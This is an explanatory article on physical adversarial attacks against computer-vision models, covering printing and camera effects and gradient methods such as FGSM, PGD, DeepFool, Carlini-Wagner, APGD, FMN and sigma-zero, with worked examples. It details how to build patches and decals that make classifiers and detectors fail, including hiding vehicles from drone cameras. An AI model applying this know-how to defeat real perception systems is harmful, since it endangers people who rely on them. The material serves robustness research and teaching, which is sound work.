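# Physical adversarial perturbations made with gradients, and how their optimality and universality are measured

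## What makes an adversarial perturbation physically realisable?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the classic example, adding faint noise that a person wouldn't notice makes an image classifier label a photograph an ostrich, though it had labelled the original correctly. A perturbation is physically realisable if someone can produce it with ink, paint, light or some other material, and it still causes an error when the model receives a camera image of the scene. Many perturbations can be produced physically but no longer cause an error once a camera has captured them.

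The ostrich example comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that adversarial perturbations can fool deep networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) used gradients to alter malicious PDF files so that malware detectors missed them. Both papers fed the altered data directly to the model. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) instead printed the altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that many still fooled the classifier.

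### Models, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its label is the class with the highest probability. An object detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the software around it usually ignores boxes that score below a threshold. An attacker can therefore make a detector miss an object without changing any label, by lowering the correct box's score below that threshold.

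The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier the usual choice is the cross-entropy,

$$J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the true class and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

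The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, to decide how to adjust the perturbation. The gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 such values, and a single backward pass through the network computes all the entries.

### Budget, goal and knowledge

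With no limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could paste in a picture of something else. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. In the same 300 by 300 image, with colour values from 0 to 255, shifting every value by 4 gives an ℓ∞ of 4, an ℓ2 of about 2,080 and an ℓ0 of all 90,000 pixels. Covering a square of 30 by 30 pixels with arbitrary colours instead reduces ℓ0 to 900 pixels, one per cent of the image, but ℓ∞ can reach 255 and ℓ2 about 13,000.

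There are two ways to pose the search. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

with all pixel values kept in their legal range. Biggio and colleagues fixed the permitted distance $d_{\max}$ and asked for the most confident error inside it. Their reason was practical: a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender nudges the threshold. The same reasoning applies with more force to print. A perturbation that barely works on the file has nothing to spare for what the printer and camera will take away.

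A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted attack raises the loss for the right output and accepts any wrong one. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Black-box access provides neither, though the attacker may still be able to query the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls all of these evasion attacks and adds a gray-box range between white-box and black-box access, which includes attackers who know the architecture but not the weights. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and NIST defends them as a way to probe the worst case. An attacker without the target's gradients can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target.

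The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reaches its stated goal. Its denominator deserves a look. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, who designed roof decals to hide vehicles from drone cameras looking down, counted only the set $\mathcal{A}$ of vehicle views that the model had handled correctly without a decal:

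$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{views in } \mathcal{A} \text{ on which the model fails under attack}}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

They also subtracted the failures that an unoptimised decal of the same size caused. For one segmentation model (a network that assigns a class to every pixel), the failure rate was 0.667 with the optimised decal and 0.173 with the unoptimised one, so about a quarter of the apparent success came from simply having a decal on the roof.

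### From file to model

On a computer, the attacked model receives exactly the pixels that the attacker wrote. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, trace the difference in the physical case to two added processes, manufacturing $\mathcal{M}$ and re-sampling $\mathcal{R}$, and write the attacked image as $x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$, where $\delta$ is the digital perturbation and $c$ stands for the conditions of the moment. The plus sign is loose for a sticker, which hides whatever lies beneath it. A closer description, in a simplified form of the one that Shrestha and colleagues use, is

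$$x' = (1-\alpha)\odot x + \alpha \odot C(T(\delta)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mask marking where the decal lies in the picture, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $T$ warps the pattern to match the viewpoint, and $C$ represents the effects of printing and lighting.

The perturbation starts as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells for a decal 2 metres wide. At this stage the attacker controls every cell.

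The next constraint is the printer, which can reproduce only a limited range of colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared the scanned colours with the intended ones. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid. The attacker can choose the printer and restrict the pattern to colours it can print, but cannot make the inks any brighter.

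The surface also limits which perturbations are realisable. A decal has to fit on one flat panel, so a digital test that lets it run across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed uses a decal that nobody could apply. Gloss and curvature also change how the pattern looks. The attacker usually chooses the material and position, within the limits set by the object.

An attacker has little control over light, since the time of day, shadow and weather all change the colours that leave the surface. Uniform changes in light do relatively little harm to a perturbation. When Kurakin and colleagues simulated distortions one at a time, changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the adversarial images from their two simpler methods and fewer than 20 per cent from their most finely tuned one. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 per cent of the images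 from the iterative methods.

The lens and sensor add blur and noise, and distance makes both worse. In the drone setting, each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the 2-metre decal spans about 36 pixels, and its some 65,000 designed cells are recorded as fewer than 1,300 pixels. The sensor averages away any finer texture, however well the printer rendered it. Noise is present even when nothing moves. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras, and on average 78 per cent of the pixels differed between consecutive shots. That count includes differences of a single level, so it overstates the disturbance, but the largest change at any one pixel averaged 75 levels out of 255. An attacker may be able to guess the camera's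 position, but nobody can control this noise.

Software then crops, compresses and resizes the picture to the dimensions the model expects. A misalignment of a pixel or two here can move a fine pattern off the image detail it was computed for. The final stage is the model, which the attacker does not alter and may know perfectly or not at all.

Biton and colleagues also measured the loss over the whole chain, with patches for five objects and two detectors. Average confidence in the object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial machine and photographed from half a metre. They used two standard patch attacks at default settings, which were not designed for the chain, so the figures are little evidence of what a more careful attacker could achieve. Designing for the chain does not guarantee success either. Shrestha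 and colleagues printed their decals to scale, photographed them on die-cast vehicles and recorded no successes, but the trial was too small to rule out the success rate of 0.121 found in simulation.

### What can be built

A faint change to a whole image can be physically made only where the attacker supplies the whole image, as with a printed photograph or a poster. An attacker who alters a road sign, for example, cannot also alter the sky behind it. Faint changes do work in that narrow setting. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) printed six images with no colour value changed by more than 4 levels out of 255, and a standard classifier misclassified all six.

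An adversarial patch is confined to one region, where the pixels may change freely. This makes the pattern easy to notice, but it also allows large, bold differences that survive blur. A patch is also the easiest kind of physical perturbation to make, since it only has to be printed and glued on. However, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the optimisation normally pastes the patch onto a flat picture, which doesn't match how the patch looks on a curved object or when the camera moves round it.

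A texture wrapped over a three-dimensional object, such as the paintwork of a car or the print on a shirt, is visible from any direction because it covers every side. It costs more to make than a perturbation on one side, and the attacker needs a renderer that predicts how the surface will look from each direction. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies physical robustness and transfer to other models as two remaining bottlenecks for such textures.

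Projected light doesn't alter the object and can change from one second to the next. Biton and colleagues used this to compute a patch directly on the target with a projector and a camera in a loop, so they didn't need a printer. They did need a stationary object, a clear line of sight and a suitable surface, preferably a pale one. According to *VIPA* (2026), it is often difficult for existing projector attacks to combine a high success rate with stealth, especially in complex scenes and varying light.

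The remaining option is to interfere with the camera itself. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, sort physical attacks by whether the attacker intervenes at the object, at the camera, or in the space between them. Their camera category includes an attack that exploits the row-by-row readout of some sensors. A change to the lens or sensor can affect every picture the camera takes, whatever is in front of it. But the attacker generally needs access to someone else's camera, so the threat model differs from that of a sticker on a sign.

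### Three things to measure

One can judge a perturbation by whether it survives the physical chain, how close it comes to the best possible perturbation under the same budget, and how widely it works across images, models and complete systems. The literature doesn't always separate these properties. Wei and colleagues use "robustness" for holding up across models and scenes as well as under physical constraints, whereas the 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues uses separate terms for environmental robustness, transfer between models and generalisation across categories. The finer division is better because experiments show that a perturbation can have one of these properties without another.

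The printouts of Xu and colleagues show that a perturbation can be strong digitally but fail to survive printing and photographing, or be weaker digitally and survive. They ran the same iterative gradient attack, with the same budget of 4 levels, once on the image files alone and once with the real printer and camera included in the optimisation.

| Perturbation | Correct labels, digital files | Correct labels, photographed prints |
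|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Computed on the files | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Computed through printer and camera | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The first attack had a perfect score on the digital files and the second a mediocre one, but the second did better in print. The unperturbed images kept their labels after printing, so the distortion from printing weakened the first attack without changing how the images themselves were classified. Six images is a very small sample, but Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found the same effect with about a hundred. One finely tuned attack left 0 per cent of labels correct on the files but 69.6 per cent correct on photographs of the prints, compared with 76.5 per cent for clean prints. The best placement for patches can also change between simulation and print. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026)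 found that patterns around a vehicle did best in simulation, but a pattern on the vehicle did best once printed.

How widely a perturbation works is separate from how small it is. Szegedy and colleagues computed the smallest changes they could find that made a small network misread every handwritten digit in its training set. A second network with the same design but wider layers misread 6.6 per cent of the altered images. A single adversarial patch can work in many scenes, though it changes the image by much more than the minimum needed.

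## How does a gradient attack compute a perturbation?

An attacker wants the model to make a confident error, and also wants the change to the image to be small. These aims conflict, because a larger change usually allows a more confident error. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of about a hundred attack implementations, write the conflict as one problem with two objectives:

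$$\min_{\delta}\;\big(L(x+\delta,\,y),\;\|\delta\|_p\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

Here $L$ is a loss that is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong, and $d$ is the number of colour values, which now range from 0 to 1. In general no single $\delta$ minimises both objectives, so most attacks constrain one and optimise the other.

Biggio and colleagues use a fixed-budget attack, which searches within a permitted distance $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, while Szegedy and colleagues use a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fixed-budget problem is easier because, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, its constraints apply to $\delta$ directly, so an attacker who steps outside them can move back to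 the nearest permitted point. The minimum-norm problem constrains the model's label, and nobody has a simple formula for the nearest image that the model misclassifies.

Finding the smallest perturbation is harder than attacking within a fixed budget, but it gives more information. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, note that one minimum-norm run per image yields the model's accuracy at every budget ε, because an image misclassified at a distance of 0.03 also counts as misclassified at any larger ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε, but it can still be used to estimate the smallest perturbation. *AttackBench* does this by doubling ε each time the attack fails or halving it each time the attack succeeds, until it has a range to bisect.

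Gradient methods solve neither problem exactly, because the loss of a deep network has many local optima. If an attack finds an error at a distance of 0.03, the smallest perturbation that causes an error is no larger than 0.03, but a smaller one may exist. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore describes an attack as an upper bound on robustness.

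### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Very close to an image, the loss is roughly a linear function of the pixel values:

$$J(x+\delta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_xJ(x,y).$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each value may move by up to ε regardless of what the others do. To raise this linear approximation as far as possible, the attacker moves every value up by ε where the gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative:

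$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y)\big).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one backward pass. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an input value with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 10. For an ℓ2 budget, the corresponding step is $\varepsilon\nabla J/\|\nabla J\|_2$, which keeps the proportions between the gradient's entries. A targeted version uses the loss for the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step.

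FGSM's weakness is that it uses the slope at the original image only, but steps to the edge of the budget. Carlini and Wagner remark that its designers aimed for speed and did not try to find the smallest perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard report in *DeepFool* (2015) that on some datasets, no value of ε let FGSM fool a classifier on every image.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

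Kurakin and colleagues, whose printed photographs came up earlier, replaced the single long step with several short ones and recomputed the gradient after each. The general form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called the most popular white-box attack of the time. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

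$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_xJ(x^{(k)},y)\Big),$$

where η is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted images and $P_S$ moves a point to the nearest member of $S$. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" fits only if one thinks of it as minimising the negative of the loss.) In practice each iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and take a step of size η.
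2. Project the total change back into the budget. For ℓ∞, cut any entry of $\delta$ beyond ±ε back to ±ε. For ℓ2, if $\delta$ is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction.
3. Clip every colour value to the range from 0 to 1. This cannot break the budget, because the original value was inside that range and clipping only moves the new value closer to it.

The search starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. With random starts, the attacker can run the whole search several times and keep the best result, which lowers the risk of stopping at a poor local optimum. It also helps to save the best image seen during each run. Many implementations return the last image instead, and *AttackBench* had to correct for this to compare attacks fairly.

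### Two steps by hand

Take an invented classifier with two classes and a picture made of two grey pixels, both at 0.5. Before it computes probabilities, a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Write $m$ for the logit of the right class minus the highest of the other logits. This margin is positive while the label is right and negative once it is wrong. Let the margin of the invented classifier be

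$$m=0.15-2u-v+20uv,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the changes to the two pixels. Its gradient is $(-2+20v,\;-1+20u)$. With two classes, the cross-entropy rises whenever $m$ falls, so the attacker steps against the signs of this gradient. The budget is an ℓ∞ of 0.1 and the step size is 0.06.

*Step 1.* At the original image the gradient is $(-2,-1)$. Both entries are negative, so the step raises both pixels, giving $(u,v)=(0.06,\,0.06)$. This is within the budget, so no projection is needed. The margin is now $0.15-0.12-0.06+0.072=0.042$, and the image is still classified correctly.

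*Step 2.* At the new point the gradient is $(-0.8,\,0.2)$. The second entry has changed sign, so the step raises the first pixel again but lowers the second, and the perturbation becomes $(0.12,\,0)$. The projection cuts 0.12 to the budget of 0.1. At $(0.1,\,0)$ the margin is $0.15-0.2=-0.05$, so the classifier now misclassifies the picture, whose pixel values are 0.6 and 0.5.

FGSM with the same budget would have moved in one step to $(0.1,\,0.1)$, where the margin is 0.05 and the label is still correct. A larger ε would not have changed the label, because the margin never drops below 0.0375 along that diagonal. Two further steps of PGD reach $(0.1,\,-0.1)$, where the margin is −0.15, the lowest value within the budget.

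### DeepFool: solving for the distance

FGSM and PGD both need someone to choose ε. DeepFool calculates the distance. For a linear two-class classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, whose label is the sign of $f$, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface, and the shortest route to it is a perpendicular line:

$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Because a deep network's decision boundary is curved, DeepFool replaces $w$ with the gradient at the current point, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With many classes, it computes the distance to the approximate boundary of each other class and moves toward the nearest one. Since the search often ends exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the total perturbation by 2 per cent to push the input across. The ℓ∞ version moves every value by the same amount, up or down according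 to a sign, much as FGSM does, but its formula determines the step length.

On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average DeepFool perturbation had 0.19 per cent of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7 per cent for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool because it uses ℓ2 length, while FGSM limits a perturbation's ℓ∞ length to ε. FGSM also used the same ε for every image, set large enough to fool the model on 90 per cent of them.

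DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, and the crossing point may not be the nearest one. On the two-pixel classifier, its first step goes to $(0.06,\,0.03)$ and its second to about $(0.085,\,0.026)$, where the margin has just turned negative. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.089, but the nearest misclassified point is about 0.073 away, so the perturbation is about 20 per cent longer than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

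### The Carlini-Wagner attack: a price on the error

Carlini and Wagner kept both objectives in play throughout the search by adding them together:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big).$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker is targeting. After the search reaches class $t$, the first term continues to push the perturbation to be smaller, which DeepFool doesn't do. The constant κ sets how far $z_t$ must exceed the largest other logit before $f$ stops falling. At κ = 0, it is enough for the label to change to $t$. A higher κ gives a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation.

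Szegedy and colleagues had already used such a weighted sum, with cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for $f$ on 1,000 cases with handwritten digits. With target classes drawn at random, cross-entropy and the difference of logits both succeeded every time. The average length of the perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the difference of logits. Several losses built on differences between probabilities failed on about half of the cases.

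Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, and plain clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner therefore optimised a new variable $w$ and set $x+\delta=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which gives a legal image for every $w$ because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The choice made little difference in their tests, where clipping after each step gave an average of 3.41 with the same loss. They also started the search from several random points near the original image to avoid poor local optima.

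The constant $c$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the search barely changes the original image, and if it is too large, the search reaches an error quickly but does little to keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest $c$ that works, and in their comparison of losses they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. Rony and colleagues later found that the best $c$ for different handwritten digits ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, so a value tuned on one image is of little use for another.

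### Why confident models starve cross-entropy

Cross-entropy did badly in those tests because of the way its gradient depends on confidence. In terms of the logits,

$$\nabla_xJ=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_xz_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_xz_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. When the model is almost certain, $1-p_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and they multiply every term. The logits may still respond strongly to the pixels, but hardly any of that response reaches the gradient. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around the original images and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial ones, an increase of about 500,000 times. A constant $c$ large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large by the time it arrives.

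A sign step works with small gradients because it ignores their size, but it fails when the computer rounds a gradient entry to exactly zero, because zero has no sign. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, the same attack succeeded on far more images.

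The difference of logits, $-m$ in the notation of the two-pixel example, avoids the problem by leaving the probabilities out. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed dividing by another difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. An example with three classes makes the difference concrete. Suppose that the right class has the highest logit, and multiply all three logits by ten:

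| Quantity | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 50, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy's factor, $1-p_y$ | 0.13 | 0.000000002 |
| Difference of logits | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both classifiers give the same label, but only DLR has the same value for both. In practice, DLR improves on the plain difference of logits mostly in cases where the plain difference does badly. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested, attacks using the difference of logits left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

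### Step size and gradient normalisation

A long step covers ground quickly but overshoots once the search is close to an optimum, and a short step may never get there. PGD uses one step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few iterations at most step sizes, so running it for longer achieves little. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step during the run. Writing $g$ for the loss, each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the previous movement:

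$$z^{(k+1)}=P_S\big(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\nabla g(x^{(k)})\big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

APGD sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole perturbation budget. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

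On 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, average accuracy was 54.84 per cent under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00 per cent under APGD, both with cross-entropy loss. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered accuracy to 48.53 per cent. In this experiment, the choice of loss had a much larger effect than the step rule, at least when PGD already used a good step size.

Normalisation also keeps the size of the gradient from affecting the size of the step. If the attacker adds η times the raw gradient, a gradient a million times larger moves the image a million times further. Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step exactly η long, so the gradient supplies only the direction. Taking the sign of the gradient, as FGSM and PGD do, has the same effect for ℓ∞. *AttackBench* found that nearly all its top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient in some way and that no first-placed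 attack uses a fixed step size. Normalisation alone isn't enough, since FGSM also uses it and ranks near the bottom.

### DDN and FMN: moving the budget during the search

Rony and colleagues wanted small perturbations without the search for $c$. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) takes a normalised gradient step and sets the length of the perturbation separately. In the untargeted case, each iteration does the following:

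$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\frac{\nabla_xJ}{\|\nabla_xJ\|_2},\qquad
\varepsilon\leftarrow\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon&\text{if the model is already wrong}\\(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad
\delta\leftarrow\varepsilon\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

The attack then clips the image to legal pixel values. The perturbation grows while the model classifies the image correctly and shrinks while the model misclassifies it, so the search repeatedly crosses the decision boundary. Meanwhile, the gradient steps turn $\delta$ towards directions in which a smaller perturbation causes an error. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies ε by $1-\gamma^2$, so the length also decreases slightly. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error. For 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes and the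 Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. It rescales $\delta$ to exactly length ε at every iteration, which Pintor and colleagues found unhelpful for other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) treats ε as an upper limit and projects $\delta$ only when its norm exceeds ε. FMN therefore works for ℓ0, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with a different projection for each. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

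FMN also replaces DDN's cross-entropy with the margin $m$, and uses it to estimate the budget. Until it has found an error, it sets

$$\varepsilon=\|\delta\|_p+\frac{m}{\|\nabla_x m\|_q},$$

which is the current size plus DeepFool's linear estimate of the remaining distance. The norm $q$ is the dual of $p$: ℓ1 when the budget is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 when the budget is ℓ2. On the two-pixel classifier, the first ℓ∞ estimate is $0.15/(2+1)=0.05$. The true minimum is about 0.065, so the linear estimate is a little short and later iterations have to extend it.

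After the first error, FMN multiplies ε by $1-\gamma_k$ when the model is wrong and $1+\gamma_k$ when it is right, and never lets a decrease leave ε above the size of the best perturbation so far. DDN's γ is constant, so its perturbation continues to swing by the same proportion until the end. FMN shrinks it along half a cosine wave:

$$\gamma_k=\gamma_K+\tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\Big(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big),$$

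where $k$ is the current iteration and $K$ the total. The decline is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. The gradient step shrinks on the same schedule, which lets the search settle near the boundary.

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) made FMN's loss, step-size schedule and rule for using the gradient interchangeable, so that an automatic search could choose them. The version in *HO-FMN* (2024) also starts with an unlimited ε, so that projection doesn't restrict the first steps.

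### σ-zero: changing as few values as possible

The ℓ0 norm is hard to minimize with gradients because it counts the changed pixels. Changing a pixel slightly more or slightly less leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner instead ran their ℓ2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixels that contributed least until they could freeze no more. FMN's projection is faster, but in *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) classed it among the fast attacks whose perturbations are often far from optimal.

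Their attack, σ-zero, replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can reduce:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad\sigma=0.001.$$

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum, close to the full 1 that it would add to a true count. A change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack then minimises

$$\max(m,0)+\mathbb{I}(\text{label still right})+\frac1d\hat\ell_0(\delta),$$

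where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Once the model is wrong, the first two terms are zero and only the count remains to be reduced. If the label becomes right again, the margin re-enters the objective. The switch happens automatically, so σ-zero needs no constant like $c$ to balance error against size.

The smooth function tends to leave many tiny changes that still add to the true count, so after each step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model is wrong and falls while it is right. σ-zero also uses two techniques from the earlier attacks. It divides the gradient by its largest entry, and it shrinks both the step size and the adjustments to τ along a cosine curve. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for every model and dataset they tested.

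σ-zero counts the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. It can change values anywhere in the image, whereas an adversarial patch must be one connected, printable region.

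## Why does following the gradient give strong perturbations, and when does it fail?

FGSM, PGD and the minimum-norm attacks all take their direction from the gradient. A purely linear model shows how much that direction is worth. Suppose the model's score is $w\cdot x$, with one weight for each of $d$ input values. The gradient of the score is $w$ itself, so an ℓ∞ step of size ε along its signs changes the score by

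$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^d|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

If the attacker instead chooses each sign by a coin toss, most of the increases and decreases cancel. The change has mean zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

Suppose a model has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and ε is 0.01. The gradient step changes the score by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, while a random step typically changes it by $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.01^2}=0.01$. The ratio is 100, which is $\sqrt d$ for $d=10{,}000$ weights. This is the largest possible ratio, and it occurs when the weights are equal in size. If they follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 80, and if one weight is much larger than all the others combined, it is close to 1. A random step could match the gradient step's change of 1.0 only if all 10,000 of its signs happened to be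 the same as the gradient step's.

An attacker who uses a patch can change fewer values, so each must change more. By the same sum, if the patch covers only 100 of the 10,000 values, each has to change by 1.0, the whole range from black to white, to move the score by the same amount.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact optimum within an ℓ∞ budget (ignoring the limits on pixel values). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent. People can still read the digits even at this budget, because the original images are almost pure black and white.

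### Are deep networks linear enough?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that the same reasoning applies to deep networks, because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Its main evidence was that a step computed as if the network were linear usually works. With the same ε, FGSM made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits. Training the network on digits with random noise of ±0.25 on every pixel lowered the error rate on FGSM images only to 86.2 per cent, while adversarial training, which here means training on FGSM images, lowered it to 17.9 per cent. This difference is what one would expect if random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

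In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the linear approximation more directly. If it holds, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xJ\|_1$, so networks with larger gradients should be easier to fool. Across many small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods, vulnerability followed average gradient size almost exactly. Penalising large gradients during training protected against iterative attacks about as well as training on images perturbed with PGD. However, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of its range, while tests on CIFAR-10 often allow about 3 per cent.

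There is some evidence that models stay approximately linear over larger distances as well. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the length of the gradient changes little on the way from an image to its adversarial version. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots in which the decision boundary near CIFAR-10 images looks roughly straight.

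The best evidence against local linearity comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019). Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they consist of many flat pieces joined at creases. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every crease on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. If the linear explanation were strictly true, both images would lie on the same piece, but the line crossed many creases. At the median on one dataset, it crossed them 1.36 times as densely as a random line did, although about a quarter of the images showed no excess. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250 per cent.

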